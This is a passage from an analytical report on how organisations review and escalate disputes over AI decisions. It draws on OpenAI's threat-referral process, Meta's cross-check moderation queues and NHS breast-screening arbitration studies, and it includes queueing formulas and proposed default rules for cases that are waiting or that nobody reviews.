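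A referral doesn't guarantee action either. The first phase of the same inquiry examined a killer who had been referred to Britain's counter-extremism programme three times, and found that he could and should have been stopped. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports the province's claim that a warning from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. It might have, but someone outside the company would still have had to act on the warning, and police can lose track of cases too.

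A single terrible outcome is a poor guide to where the threshold should be, and so is the case of the Texas teenager, who hasn't committed any violence that employees know of. OpenAI could learn more by following up every disputed case, whether or not it was referred, as far as public records allow.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter describes criteria that no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company has in effect come to agree with the employees who objected about the particular account.

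The letter says this work began "several months" before February 2026, but not when the new criteria took effect. If they were in place before the shooting, they would have covered an account that OpenAI had already reviewed and closed. A list of refusals that staff had disputed would have given someone a reason to reopen the case. Any organisation that loosens a standard should apply the new version to the cases its reviewers argued about under the old one. There are few such cases, and some may still be live.

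In the review process OpenAI described in April 2026, the first person to read a flagged conversation can find a violation, send the case for closer review, dismiss it or lower its priority. The closer review rates the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

The first reviewer has discretion over whether to escalate a case. If the reviewer dismisses a dangerous case, it goes no further unless OpenAI also samples dismissals, which the description doesn't mention. Users can appeal a ban, but the description includes no similar way for an employee to challenge the company's decision not to call the police.

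On 30 October 2026, in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, at least about 27 times the older range of 15 to 30. The older figure comes from unnamed sources and may count something slightly different, but that probably doesn't account for the whole increase. A looser standard for referral, better detection, more users or more dangerous users would also explain it.

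Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new level of referrals is right. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. The number of cases that staff wanted to refer and leaders refused also matters. If investigators recommended 210 referrals and the company made 200, their old disagreement is largely resolved, but if they recommended 2,000, they still disagree about which cases to refer. OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, could show which is true by publishing the number of referrals recommended and the number made.

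### Channels that require an answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has long run a formal channel for dissent called the Differing Professional Opinion programme. Under the rules used into the early 2020s, an employee who could not resolve a disagreement informally submitted a written statement of the agency's position, her own position, and what might go wrong if the agency did not change course. A manager then appointed a panel of people who had not worked on the issue, including one from a list that the employee proposed. The panel wrote a report, a senior official made a decision and explained it to her, and she could appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The NRC published a summary and could release the full file if she wanted it to.

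Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the channel in 2013. He argued that new findings about nearby faults meant the plant no longer met the earthquake requirements of its licence. The panel disagreed with him, and in 2014 the agency turned down his appeal. He still got a written answer from people who had not made the original decision, and outsiders could read both sides.

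The NRC's process takes months, which is acceptable for a dispute over what "imminent" should mean but too slow when a person may attack next week. A company that reviews threats therefore also needs a much quicker route for single cases. A reviewer who still objects after hearing the decision could take it to another executive, outside the first one's chain of command, who has to reply within hours. The reply should state which part of the standard the case did not meet and what new evidence would change the answer. In June 2025, a finding of "credible but not imminent" would have given the company a reason to watch for a second account and review the case again in a month.

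In the invented example, reviewers raise 135 objections per 1,000 AI decisions, and most are mistaken. Answering all of them in writing, at ten minutes each, would take more than 22 hours. If reviewers could demand a written reply only when they still disagreed after an informal explanation, and one objection in ten reached that point, the written replies would take just over two hours.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, similarly requires the largest AI developers to give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. That meets one of the demands in the 2024 letter. But the channel is mainly for catastrophic risks, which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. A dispute over one flagged account would normally fall outside the channel's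 scope.

Internal channels also share a weakness, since the company that made the decision runs them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to NPR that only people who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. An outside body would help, but reviewers can't give it the private conversations of people who may have done nothing wrong. They could submit the wording of the standard and an anonymised version of the case, which is all an outsider needs to judge whether the threshold makes sense. Decisions about a named person who may be an immediate danger would still have to stay with someone inside the company or go to the police.

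## Planning for delay, limited capacity and cases nobody reviews

A senior person has to find time to review each dissent, whatever route it takes. An escalation trigger only puts the case in a queue. If nobody gets to it, the default action takes effect, however good the reviewer's reasons for dissenting were.

### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

Suppose the AI system in the invented example makes its 1,000 decisions every day, so the two reviewers send 187 disputes a day to an upper tier that can settle 200. If disputes rise by 53%, a figure from research described in the next section, the upper tier receives about 286 cases a day and leaves about 86 unsettled. After a month, about 2,600 cases are waiting, which would take about 13 days to clear even if no new ones arrived.

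Two formulas describe the problem:

backlog = (daily arrivals − daily capacity) × days

days to clear it = backlog / (new daily capacity − daily arrivals)

The second formula shows how slowly a backlog clears. If the organisation raises capacity to 300 after a month, the upper tier has only 14 spare reviews a day and needs about six months to catch up. Even with the original 187 disputes a day, it has only 13 spare reviews a day and needs two weeks to make up for one lost day. If the senior staff have weekends off, they can't keep up, because they settle 1,000 cases a week while 1,309 arrive.

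The order in which the upper tier takes cases determines which cases wait. If it takes the oldest first, a new case waits about 13 days by the end of the month, even if it concerns a threat to someone's life. If it takes the most serious first, threats get an answer the same day, but the 86 least serious disputes each day, 30% of all disputes, never get an answer.

### Cross-check as it worked in 2022

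Meta's cross-check system gave extra reviews to posts that Meta especially wanted to avoid removing by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that the system persistently selected more cases than Meta had reviewers for. Meta was then making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even a 1% error rate would have meant a million mistakes a day. Cross-check addressed only wrongful removals. When an AI system or a reviewer found that a selected post broke the rules, Meta generally left it up until more people had looked at it.

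Posts entered cross-check by two routes:

- The list route guaranteed extra human review to certain accounts, such as those of officials, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. According to Meta, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021.
- The ranked route was open to anyone's posts. An algorithm ordered them by factors such as likely reach, the chance of a mistake, and how sensitive the topic and the account were.

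A post on the list route could go through five reviews:

1. An AI system or a reviewer found a violation.
2. A regional team that knew the language and the local context checked the finding.
3. The Early Response Team checked it again. This was the first team that could authorise a removal, and it could also make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts.
4. The same team reviewed the post with policy specialists and with public policy, communications and legal staff.
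5. Meta's global leaders decided.

The chain was one-sided because a finding of no violation at any review from the second onwards ended the process and left the post up. The Early Response Team could call for the fourth review when "there is disagreement among internal stakeholders on how to respond". Dissent could therefore escalate a case, but someone who argued that a post was dangerous might keep it online longer by doing so.

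The extra time didn't always add knowledge. The Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on translations and notes from the regional team.

A final decision on the list route took more than five days on average. Decisions took about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post spent 222 days in the queue. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views while it is new, so a post that broke the rules could reach most of its audience before anyone removed it.

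In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent. The Guardian reported that the posted video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog and said it prioritized more severe cases. The Oversight Board found it difficult to understand why Meta had not prioritized this one.

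Regional teams had to review the list cases first and gave the ranked cases whatever time remained, sometimes with help from outside contractors. If nobody reviewed a ranked post within two to four days, it timed out and Meta applied the original decision.

Reviewers on the ranked route overturned about 80% of the original decisions they checked around February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. The rate may have been lower among the posts that timed out, since the algorithm tried to put likely mistakes near the front of the queue. The Board still considered it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of the timed-out posts.

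This kind of timeout causes both sorts of harm. A post that breaks the rules stays up during its most-viewed days, and a harmless post still comes down.

### What Meta changed

In its replies to the Board's 32 recommendations, Meta promised deadlines for reviews and plans for sudden surges. It agreed to clear the list route's backlog without having the algorithm select fewer posts. It said it already removed some extremely severe content while a review was pending, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's description of posts staying fully accessible. It declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review.

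The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) reports Meta's statement that it had cleared the list route's backlog. For 90% of cases, resolution time fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. That cut would turn five days into about five hours. But the figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so it would not show another 222-day wait.

Meta also shortened by 55% a separate list of accounts exempt from particular penalties. In 2022 those exemptions had blocked about 1,000 enforcement actions a day. They applied automatically, so by design nobody reviewed these cases.

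In January 2025, Meta overhauled its moderation to reduce wrongful removals. It said it would require higher confidence before its systems removed a post, would more often require several reviewers to agree on a removal, and had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting. A model can assess a post in seconds, so it could reduce the load on human reviewers. But if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first system, it will confirm them.

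By May 2025, Meta was also using language models to screen some posts out of human review when it was "highly confident" that they did not break its rules, according to WYSU (2025). Meta said this gave reviewers more time for content more likely to be harmful. Meta would still need to check a sample of the screened-out posts for mistakes.

Around the same time, Meta wanted to extend cross-check's protection to more users. According to Turner, it consulted the Board and put more money into Dynamic Multi Review, its system of repeated reviews and majority votes. Extra votes also take reviewers' time, so this approach needs either more reviewers or fewer other cases.

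Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would soon cut back on outside vendors. Outside reviewers were a reserve for the ranked route in 2022, so the cuts could make timeouts more common there unless AI models take over those reviews. The current state of the two routes is unclear because Meta doesn't mention cross-check in its March 2026 announcement of AI-first enforcement.

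The Board's co-chairs responded to that announcement within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that better models could reduce wrongful removals and spare people from reading odious material. They also asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

Published figures show why spare capacity still matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and that ceiling would allow 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion. The same page reports that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Operators that let users appeal should expect a surge of cases after a bug like that.

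In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that they were working in "skeleton teams" after layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Meta replied that users can appeal. But even if appeals fell by 13%, in line with Meta's figure for its models' errors, a team that had lost half its staff would have 74% more appeals per person.

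### Acting first or waiting

When the upper tier can't decide immediately, the organisation has to choose between acting on the AI decision now and holding off. For a post that the AI wants to remove, the choice depends on three quantities: *p*, the chance that the post really breaks the rules; *h*, the damage per day if it does and stays up; and *w*, the damage per day from hiding a harmless post. Hiding it during the wait does less expected damage when

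p × h > (1 − p) × w, which means h / w > (1 − p) / p

In the invented example, the AI is right in 171 of the 187 disputes. If all its decisions were removals, hiding the posts would be better unless hiding a harmless one did more than about 11 times as much damage as leaving a bad one up. On Meta's ranked route, p was only about 0.2 to 0.3, assuming the later reviewers' verdicts were correct. Hiding a post first would make sense there only if leaving a bad one up did at least two to four times as much damage as hiding a harmless one.

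That supports the Board's main proposal, which was to hide or remove severe content at once and use milder measures for the rest. A platform can show a post to fewer people, slow its spread, or cover it with a notice that a review is pending. These measures are useful when nobody yet knows who is right because they are easy to reverse.

The formula is accurate only if damage builds up evenly, which it rarely does. If a post gets most of its views on the first day, hiding it on the third achieves little. Some outcomes also can't be reversed. A platform can restore a hidden post in a second, but an organisation can't undo a police visit or an attack that a visit would have prevented. In such cases, neither default is safe, so the only good option is to keep the wait very short.

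One possible set of defaults would be:

| Case | While it waits | If nobody reviews it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images apparently posted without consent | Hide them | Keep them hidden and alert a deputy |
| A disputed song lyric | Leave it up | Leave it up and record that nobody reviewed it |
| Permanent deletion of an account | Suspend the account but keep its data | Restore access, unless the suspected violation is severe |
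| A possible referral to the police | Have someone on call read it now | Pass it to a deputy within hours, and never let it expire |

The Board also wanted Meta to adjust its defaults over time based on overturn rates. If reviewers almost never overturned a certain kind of removal, for example, Meta could act sooner on similar posts. Meta declined, arguing that using such figures could create an assumption of guilt before the review, and it was particularly wary of generalising by region. That worry is reasonable if the company would treat everyone who writes in a certain language more harshly, but Meta could have used overturn rates by type of violation and left language out. Any default also involves an assumption, since leaving a post up for three days treats it as harmless and removing it after a timeout treats it as a violation.

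### Deadlines and absent reviewers

Meta's targets for the regional team's review ranged from 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. A target like this does little unless it triggers some action before the time runs out. For instance, the software might alert a second person after half the time has passed and move the case to that person after three-quarters.

What happens after a timeout should depend on how much scrutiny the case has already had. Meta said it would explore using timeouts on the list route during surges, letting the previous reviewer's decision stand. That is fairly safe if the regional team has already confirmed a violation, because someone who knows the language has read the post. On the ranked route, an AI system alone might have made the previous decision.

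The record should also show that the case timed out. If it shows only "removed", anyone who later handles an appeal will assume that a senior reviewer agreed with the removal. Someone should check a sample of the cases that timed out afterwards.

Deadlines cannot fix delays caused by absent reviewers. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that a Meta insider told the Guardian they had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about an issue, only to find that the teams no longer existed. Software can keep sending cases to such a team indefinitely, so each type of case needs a named owner and deputy, and someone should check the names whenever the organisation restructures.

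The deputy also needs the owner's full authority. If only one executive may approve a police referral and the deputy can only take messages, cases go unreferred by default whenever that executive is on holiday. Night cover is harder, because Meta told the Board that it might not be able to staff every language in every time zone, so it might have to choose between a quick review through translation and a slower one by someone who speaks the language. In a severe case, a reviewer could use the translation to decide whether to hide the post, and leave the final decision to a colleague who speaks the language and will be available in six hours.

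### Deciding openly what goes unreviewed

When 286 disputes arrive in a day and the upper tier can settle only 200, 86 will go without a senior review that day. The organisation can choose which ones by raising the threshold for escalation, or it can leave the queue as it is and let the remaining disputes expire.

The Board told Meta not to reduce its backlog by artificially raising the threshold. This made sense for the ranked route, where reviewers were overturning most of the decisions they saw, so more reviews were worth paying for. But hiring and training reviewers takes time, and until they are in place, raising the threshold openly is better than letting cases expire. A manager can announce that disputes about spam will not go to the upper tier for the next month, tell the reviewers why, and set a date for ending the restriction. Users then get their answer immediately instead of after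 four days, and anyone who disagrees with the restriction knows who decided on it and can object to them.

Even when nobody manages a queue, some cases also get priority over others, perhaps for reasons nobody would defend. At Meta, a business partner's post was guaranteed a review, while an ordinary user's post that the algorithm had marked as a likely mistake might time out. The Board suggested reserving some of the most specialised reviewers' time for ranked cases. Meta replied only that it would explore letting more reviewers make the same exceptions as those specialists, which it had avoided in the past because it found that quality and consistency suffered.

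The invented example has the same trade-off. An organisation could send the 86 leftover disputes to ordinary reviewers instead of letting the AI decisions stand. As with the third reviewer earlier, this does less damage only if *r* is above about 1.3, so it makes more sense for threats than for spam.

Before leaving any cases unreviewed, the upper tier should check whether the extra cases have a common cause. Suppose a new song appears in 200 more posts a day, and reviewers split evenly on whether its lyrics count as threats. That would add about 100 disputes a day, enough to account for the whole 53% rise. One senior reviewer could rule on the lyrics in an afternoon, and the team could apply the ruling to every post in the queue that contains them.

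## What senior reviewers do with the dissent they receive

Breast screening offers the best measure of how often real senior reviewers err. Warren and colleagues ran the largest such test, in the NHS. In their study, the AI acted as the second reader, so when it recalled a woman whom the first reader had passed, the arbitrators had to judge its dissent.

### The NHS arbitration study

The researchers selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly screened in 2016. Google's AI system could not read 4,354 of the cases, for example because of implants, and another 44 had unclear records. That left 45,602 women.

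For each woman, the researchers compared two arrangements. One used two specialists' original verdicts, and the other kept the first specialist's verdict but replaced the second's with the AI's. Centre 1 sent only disagreements to arbitration, while centre 2 sent every recall, even if both readers agreed on it.

Working in pairs, 22 specialists carried out new arbitrations of 8,732 cases from the two arrangements. They looked at the mammogram and the previous one, if any, before seeing the earlier readers' notes and any boxes the AI had drawn. Each pair agreed on a verdict and marked whatever it wanted examined. No patient's care depended on the result, which may have affected the pairs' judgments, but the conditions were the same for both arrangements.

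Follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough to count cancers found between screenings and at the next one. In the table, "before" means at least one reader had recalled the woman.

| | Two people: before / after arbitration | Person and AI: before / after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, cancers that surfaced between screenings (136) | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
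| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |
| Specificity (44,879 women without cancer) | 91.3% / 96.5% | 88.2% / 96.8% |

The arbitrators did most of what arbitration in a screening programme is meant to do. In the AI arrangement, they spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, and specificity was slightly higher than with two human readers.

The arbitrators also removed nearly all of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the person and the AI had between them flagged 473 of the 723 cancers, compared with 403 for two people. The arbitrators dropped 117 of the cancers flagged by the person and the AI and 56 of those flagged by two people, leaving 356 and 347. The remaining difference of nine could easily be due to chance. Both arrangements met the study's standard for being no worse than the other, but the AI didn't lead to earlier diagnosis,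 which was the main hope for it.

In a companion study of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with the AI at five NHS services. The simulation left out arbitration and estimated that 17.7% more cancers would be detected. With real arbitrators, the gain was under 3%.

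### The 93 correct recalls that arbitrators overruled

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 dropped cancers. The NHS had found 13 of those 93 at the original screening, while 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next one.

Specialists who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or would later appear, for 84 of the 93. Comparing those marks with the AI's boxes gives the best clue to what went wrong:

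- In 36 cases, the AI had not marked the cancer. It was right to recall the woman, but for the wrong spot.
- In 24 cases, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 cases, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- In 4 cases, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one of them.

Previous mammograms probably mattered too. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arrangement. Arbitrators knew that the AI didn't use earlier images. If a patch of tissue had looked the same three years earlier, they had a reason to dismiss it that was not available to the AI.

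The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arrangement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have just overruled a verdict will naturally say they disliked it.

Arbitrators were usually correct when they overruled the AI. Besides the 93 women with cancer, they rejected the recall for 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had recalled. About 96% of the 2,400 overruled recalls therefore concerned women who stayed free of cancer. Even so, about one in 26 of the overruled women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with one in 63 of all the women in the study.

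### Half the reading, half as many arbitrations again

The 53% rise in disputes that swamped the upper tier in the previous section's example comes from this study.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to arbitration | Disagreements | Every recall | |
| Human screen readings | 46,038 → 23,019 | 45,166 → 22,583 | −50% |
| Arbitrations | 891 → 2,158 (+142%) | 2,558 → 3,125 (+22%) | +53% |

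Centre 2 had the smaller increase largely because its panels already reviewed every recall. A manager who planned for the same 22% increase at a centre with the other rule would have been short of arbitrators within days.

The saving in readings falls to 46% once the cases the AI can't read go back to two people. Warren and colleagues put the saving in total reading time at 40%, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but their own counts give about 34% on that assumption. Kelly and colleagues used the same assumption for their five services and got 32%.

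Even the lower figures are large savings, but they aren't spread evenly across the tiers. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. Replacing the second reader in such a service frees people on the lower tier but takes more time from the specialists, who are harder to find.

### What panels did when the AI disagreed with the human readers

The NHS arbitrators reviewed old cases. Three prospective studies followed panels making live decisions about whether to call women back when the AI had flagged them but the routine human readers had not.

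*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) covers 54,991 women in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram independently, and a flag from any of them sent the case to a consensus discussion.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) kept routine reading unchanged for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. When routine reading ended without a recall but the AI indicated one, two or three senior readers reviewed the case using the AI's outlines. For some of these women, one routine reader had wanted a recall but an arbitrator had decided against it.

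The German study is *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's output. Any case with the AI's top score of 10 then also went to the usual consensus meeting of the same two radiologists and a programme director. The meeting's caseload rose 61%, from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838.

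| Study | Flags from the AI alone | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| de Vries and colleagues (including some flags that one reader shared) | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 1.2 |

All three panels found cancers that routine double reading had missed. In Aberdeen, a third reader who could not see the AI's opinion had already cleared four of the 11 cases in ordinary arbitration. A second panel that could see the AI's mark reversed that decision.

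The German meeting recalled about four times as large a share of the AI's flags as the other two panels, yet found roughly the same number of cancers per flag. This comparison is rough because the studies used different AI systems, thresholds and populations, but it suggests that a panel that dismisses 95% of the AI's flags may not be missing many cancers that more recalls would have found.

The cancers also differed. All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI caught were of a slow-growing type, and Lehnen and colleagues say some might never have caused harm. The 11 in Aberdeen look more worrying because seven were invasive and three of the other four were high-grade.

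Two other large studies let a radiologist act on the AI's finding before any panel met. In PRAIM, the German study behind *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read each scan first. If they judged a scan normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again at a marked spot. They saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

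These flags fared far better than those in the table, partly because the AI was more selective. It would have raised an alert on only 1.5% of scans, while the Aberdeen panel had to review 12% of the women. A radiologist who accepts an alert has also confirmed that there is something to see, and can argue for it at the meeting. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

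MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, went further and showed the AI's marks to radiologists as they read the mammograms. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer aggressive interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group (43 against 59), as well as the lower overall number described earlier. The trial wasn't designed to test the difference in aggressive cancers, and nobody knows how much of it came from not having a panel review the AI's disagreements separately.

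### Distrust, caution or a poor explanation

The Swedish consensus discussions offer the most direct evidence that panels give less weight to an AI's flag than to a colleague's. When only one radiologist had flagged a woman, the panels recalled her 14.2% of the time, and nine of the 263 women recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged her, they recalled her just 4.6% of the time, but 19 of the 86 recalled had cancer. When both radiologists had flagged her and the AI had not, they recalled her 57.2% of the time, and nine of the 360 recalled had cancer. When one radiologist and the AI had flagged her, they recalled her only 38.6% of the time, but 61 of the 244 recalled had cancer.

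The AI apparently needed much stronger evidence to get the same result. But a high yield among the women recalled doesn't prove that the panels missed many cancers among the other 1,800. Perhaps 86 of the AI's flags marked something any radiologist could recognise and the rest marked nothing visible. If so, more recalls would have found very little. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers acknowledge that less obvious signs might explain the low recall rate. Their planned count of later cancers should help settle the question.

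The results for women whom radiologists had flagged and the AI had not don't depend on follow-up. The panels recalled 623 of these women and found 18 cancers, or one in 35. Similarly, radiologists in PRAIM recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 had cancer. Panels could probably pay more attention when the AI finds nothing, but they shouldn't follow it automatically. The German AI gave less than its top score to 13 cancers that people caught, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

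Simple hostility to machines is a poor explanation for why NHS reviewers overruled the AI on some cancers. After the study, 15 of the 21 specialists who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and only one didn't trust it at all. Their complaints were specific. Twelve said it flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve mentioned cases with earlier images. In support of the first complaint, Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among the top-scoring cases that their AI had flagged only for calcium deposits with a regional score below 75.

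Senior reviewers also have good reason to be cautious about findings that nobody can see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, gave three experienced radiologists 119 Swiss mammograms from women who developed cancer before their next screening, mixed with normal ones. In 82 of the 119, the radiologists' joint review found nothing that called for further tests. An AI gave scores of 50 or more out of 100 to 13.4% of those 82 and to 13.4% of a comparison group without cancer, so at that cutoff a high score did not help distinguish these cancers from scans without cancer. Among the 37 cancers with visible signs, 51.4% scored that high, so the AI was much better at finding cancers that people could also have found.

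A recall also doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. Sixteen of the 119 Swiss women had already had further tests after the screening that did not find the cancer. If the AI marks the wrong part of the breast, a recall might still find the tumour, but it might also falsely reassure the woman.

In the remaining 24 NHS cancers, the AI marked the right spot without any distracting boxes, and arbitrators still said no. A poor explanation is a plausible cause. The software showed a box but didn't give its score or say whether it had found a mass or a calcium deposit. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, report that the kind of explanation affects both accuracy and trust. But explanations added nothing for the dermatologists in the hybrid confirmation tree research, and some of the 24 tumours may have been too faint.

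Specialists also disagree with each other about such cases. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 14 radiologists reviewed 26 cancers on which an AI and earlier human readers had differed. Their agreement was poor to fair. Only about a third of their ratings for the 11 cancers that human readers had missed were "very likely" malignant. A different pair of arbitrators might well have recalled some of the 24.

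On this evidence, caution explains more of the lost cancers than distrust does. The 36 cancers that the AI failed to mark are the largest group, and arbitrators had almost no way of knowing to look elsewhere. Distrust probably accounts for some of the rest. But the Strasbourg second readers dismissed some of the AI's correct marks even when nobody had told them who had made them, so something about the marks themselves must have contributed.

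### Fresh arbitrators or the original disputants

In the German meetings, two of the three people reviewing an AI-only flag had already decided the woman didn't need to be recalled. They might defend those decisions, and nobody there argues for the AI's flag. The meetings recalled 49% of cases flagged by at least one radiologist, compared with 17% of those flagged by the AI alone. But senior readers in Aberdeen who were new to the cases recalled an even smaller share of AI-only flags, so bringing in new people doesn't by itself make reviewers accept more of them.

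Asking the original reviewers again has some advantages. They can explain what they noticed and why they dismissed it, and they learn what they overlooked. A sensible compromise is to ask the original reviewer first, as in PRAIM, and send the case to someone new if she rejects the alert. The second step would have been manageable in PRAIM, with 1,156 rejections among 260,739 women. In moderation, the first reviewer could likewise get one chance to reconsider a post before it goes to an arbitrator who has never seen it.

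A panel that includes the original reviewers could also ask one member to make the best case for the flag before anyone votes. This takes a minute and gives the AI's dissent an advocate, which a human dissenter has automatically.

Panel members need to know what standard to apply. The Aberdeen readers had instructions to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. Without guidance, panels may apply very different standards. At the NHS centre that arbitrated every recall, the pairs kept 74% of the cancers in the AI arrangement and dismissed about 75% of the false alarms. Danish arbitrators settling disputes between two people kept 91% and dismissed 53%, according to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. The case mix and follow-up differed, but an organisation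 should choose between such results deliberately.

### What the arbitrators should have in front of them

In the NHS procedure, the arbitrators studied the images before seeing anyone's opinion. This protects them from anchoring and is worth copying. The procedure's weakness was that they were then shown a box with no reasons attached.

Warren and colleagues suggest improving the tool by having it name the type of abnormality, give a confidence value for each box, draw fewer superfluous boxes and use earlier mammograms. The overruled cancers averaged 1.27 wrongly placed boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. An arbitrator who has just dismissed two obviously wrong boxes will probably give the third less attention.

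A stricter threshold would help with that. The Aberdeen AI had a more specific setting that would have sent the panel 896 cases instead of 1,345 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. Fewer false alarms also make a panel's work less monotonous. Of the 8,732 NHS arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer, so a pair that rejected everything would have been right 93% of the time.

Panels could use the absence of an AI score as well as the AI's flags. Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, used AI to score the abnormalities of 2,257 women whom a German panel had recalled between 2011 and 2013. Dropping every abnormality without an AI score would have prevented about 30% of the false alarms but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. An absent score is therefore a good reason for a panel to look harder at a weak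 recall, but not to cancel it automatically.

### Written reasons for overruling

At the time of Kelly and colleagues' study, the NHS screening software required a reason for every recall, and the AI could not supply one. An organisation should also ask arbitrators for a reason whenever they dismiss a flag.

The Aberdeen study shows that recording why flags are dismissed need not take much time. Senior readers dealt with 63% of the AI's flags within 30 seconds each, and the study still recorded reasons for the dismissals. The reason was no notable change from earlier images in 53.6% of dismissals, harmless features in the marked area in 30.2%, and a calcified blood vessel in 7.0%. With these reasons, a developer would know to teach the AI to compare images over time before working on anything else.

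The recorded reasons for dismissal become more useful once outcomes are known. "No change since last time" accounts for about 690 dismissals in Aberdeen, and three-quarters of the wrongly overruled NHS cancers had earlier images. If many of the Aberdeen women whose AI marks were dismissed for that reason later develop cancer at the marked spot, the readers are relying on it too heavily; if few do, the AI is at fault. de Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers among these women, so they could check this.

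A moderation team could use a similar short list of reasons, such as "quotation", "joke between friends" or "rule doesn't cover this". The last option matters most, because it sends the disagreement to whoever writes the rules. Reasons also protect people who are overruled, as OpenAI employees reportedly were, because others can later see what the decision was based on.

### Following up the cases that arbitrators dismissed

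Arbitrators learn about their false alarms much sooner than their misses. When they recall a healthy woman, tests soon clear her. When they dismiss a cancer, it may surface two or three years later at another hospital, and they never hear of it unless somebody traces it back. People who get this lopsided feedback will tend to demand more evidence before acting. The same happens in content moderation, where reviewers hear about a wrongly removed post through an appeal but may never hear about a threat they left online.

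An organisation should keep a list of overruled flags, compare them with later outcomes and send the results to the people who made the decisions. The NHS specialists asked for similar feedback, covering the AI's predictions and the eventual diagnoses, so that they could learn when to believe the AI.

The list can also help the people on it. Recalling all 2,400 women whose AI flags the NHS arbitrators overruled would have more than doubled recalls. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups as alternatives. For example, women whose flags were overruled could be offered an extra mammogram after a year if they had a high AI score and a single clear mark. This would catch some tumours two years sooner and give the arbitrators a third option when they can't see what the AI flagged but aren't sure that nothing is there.

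## Testing whether a review design works

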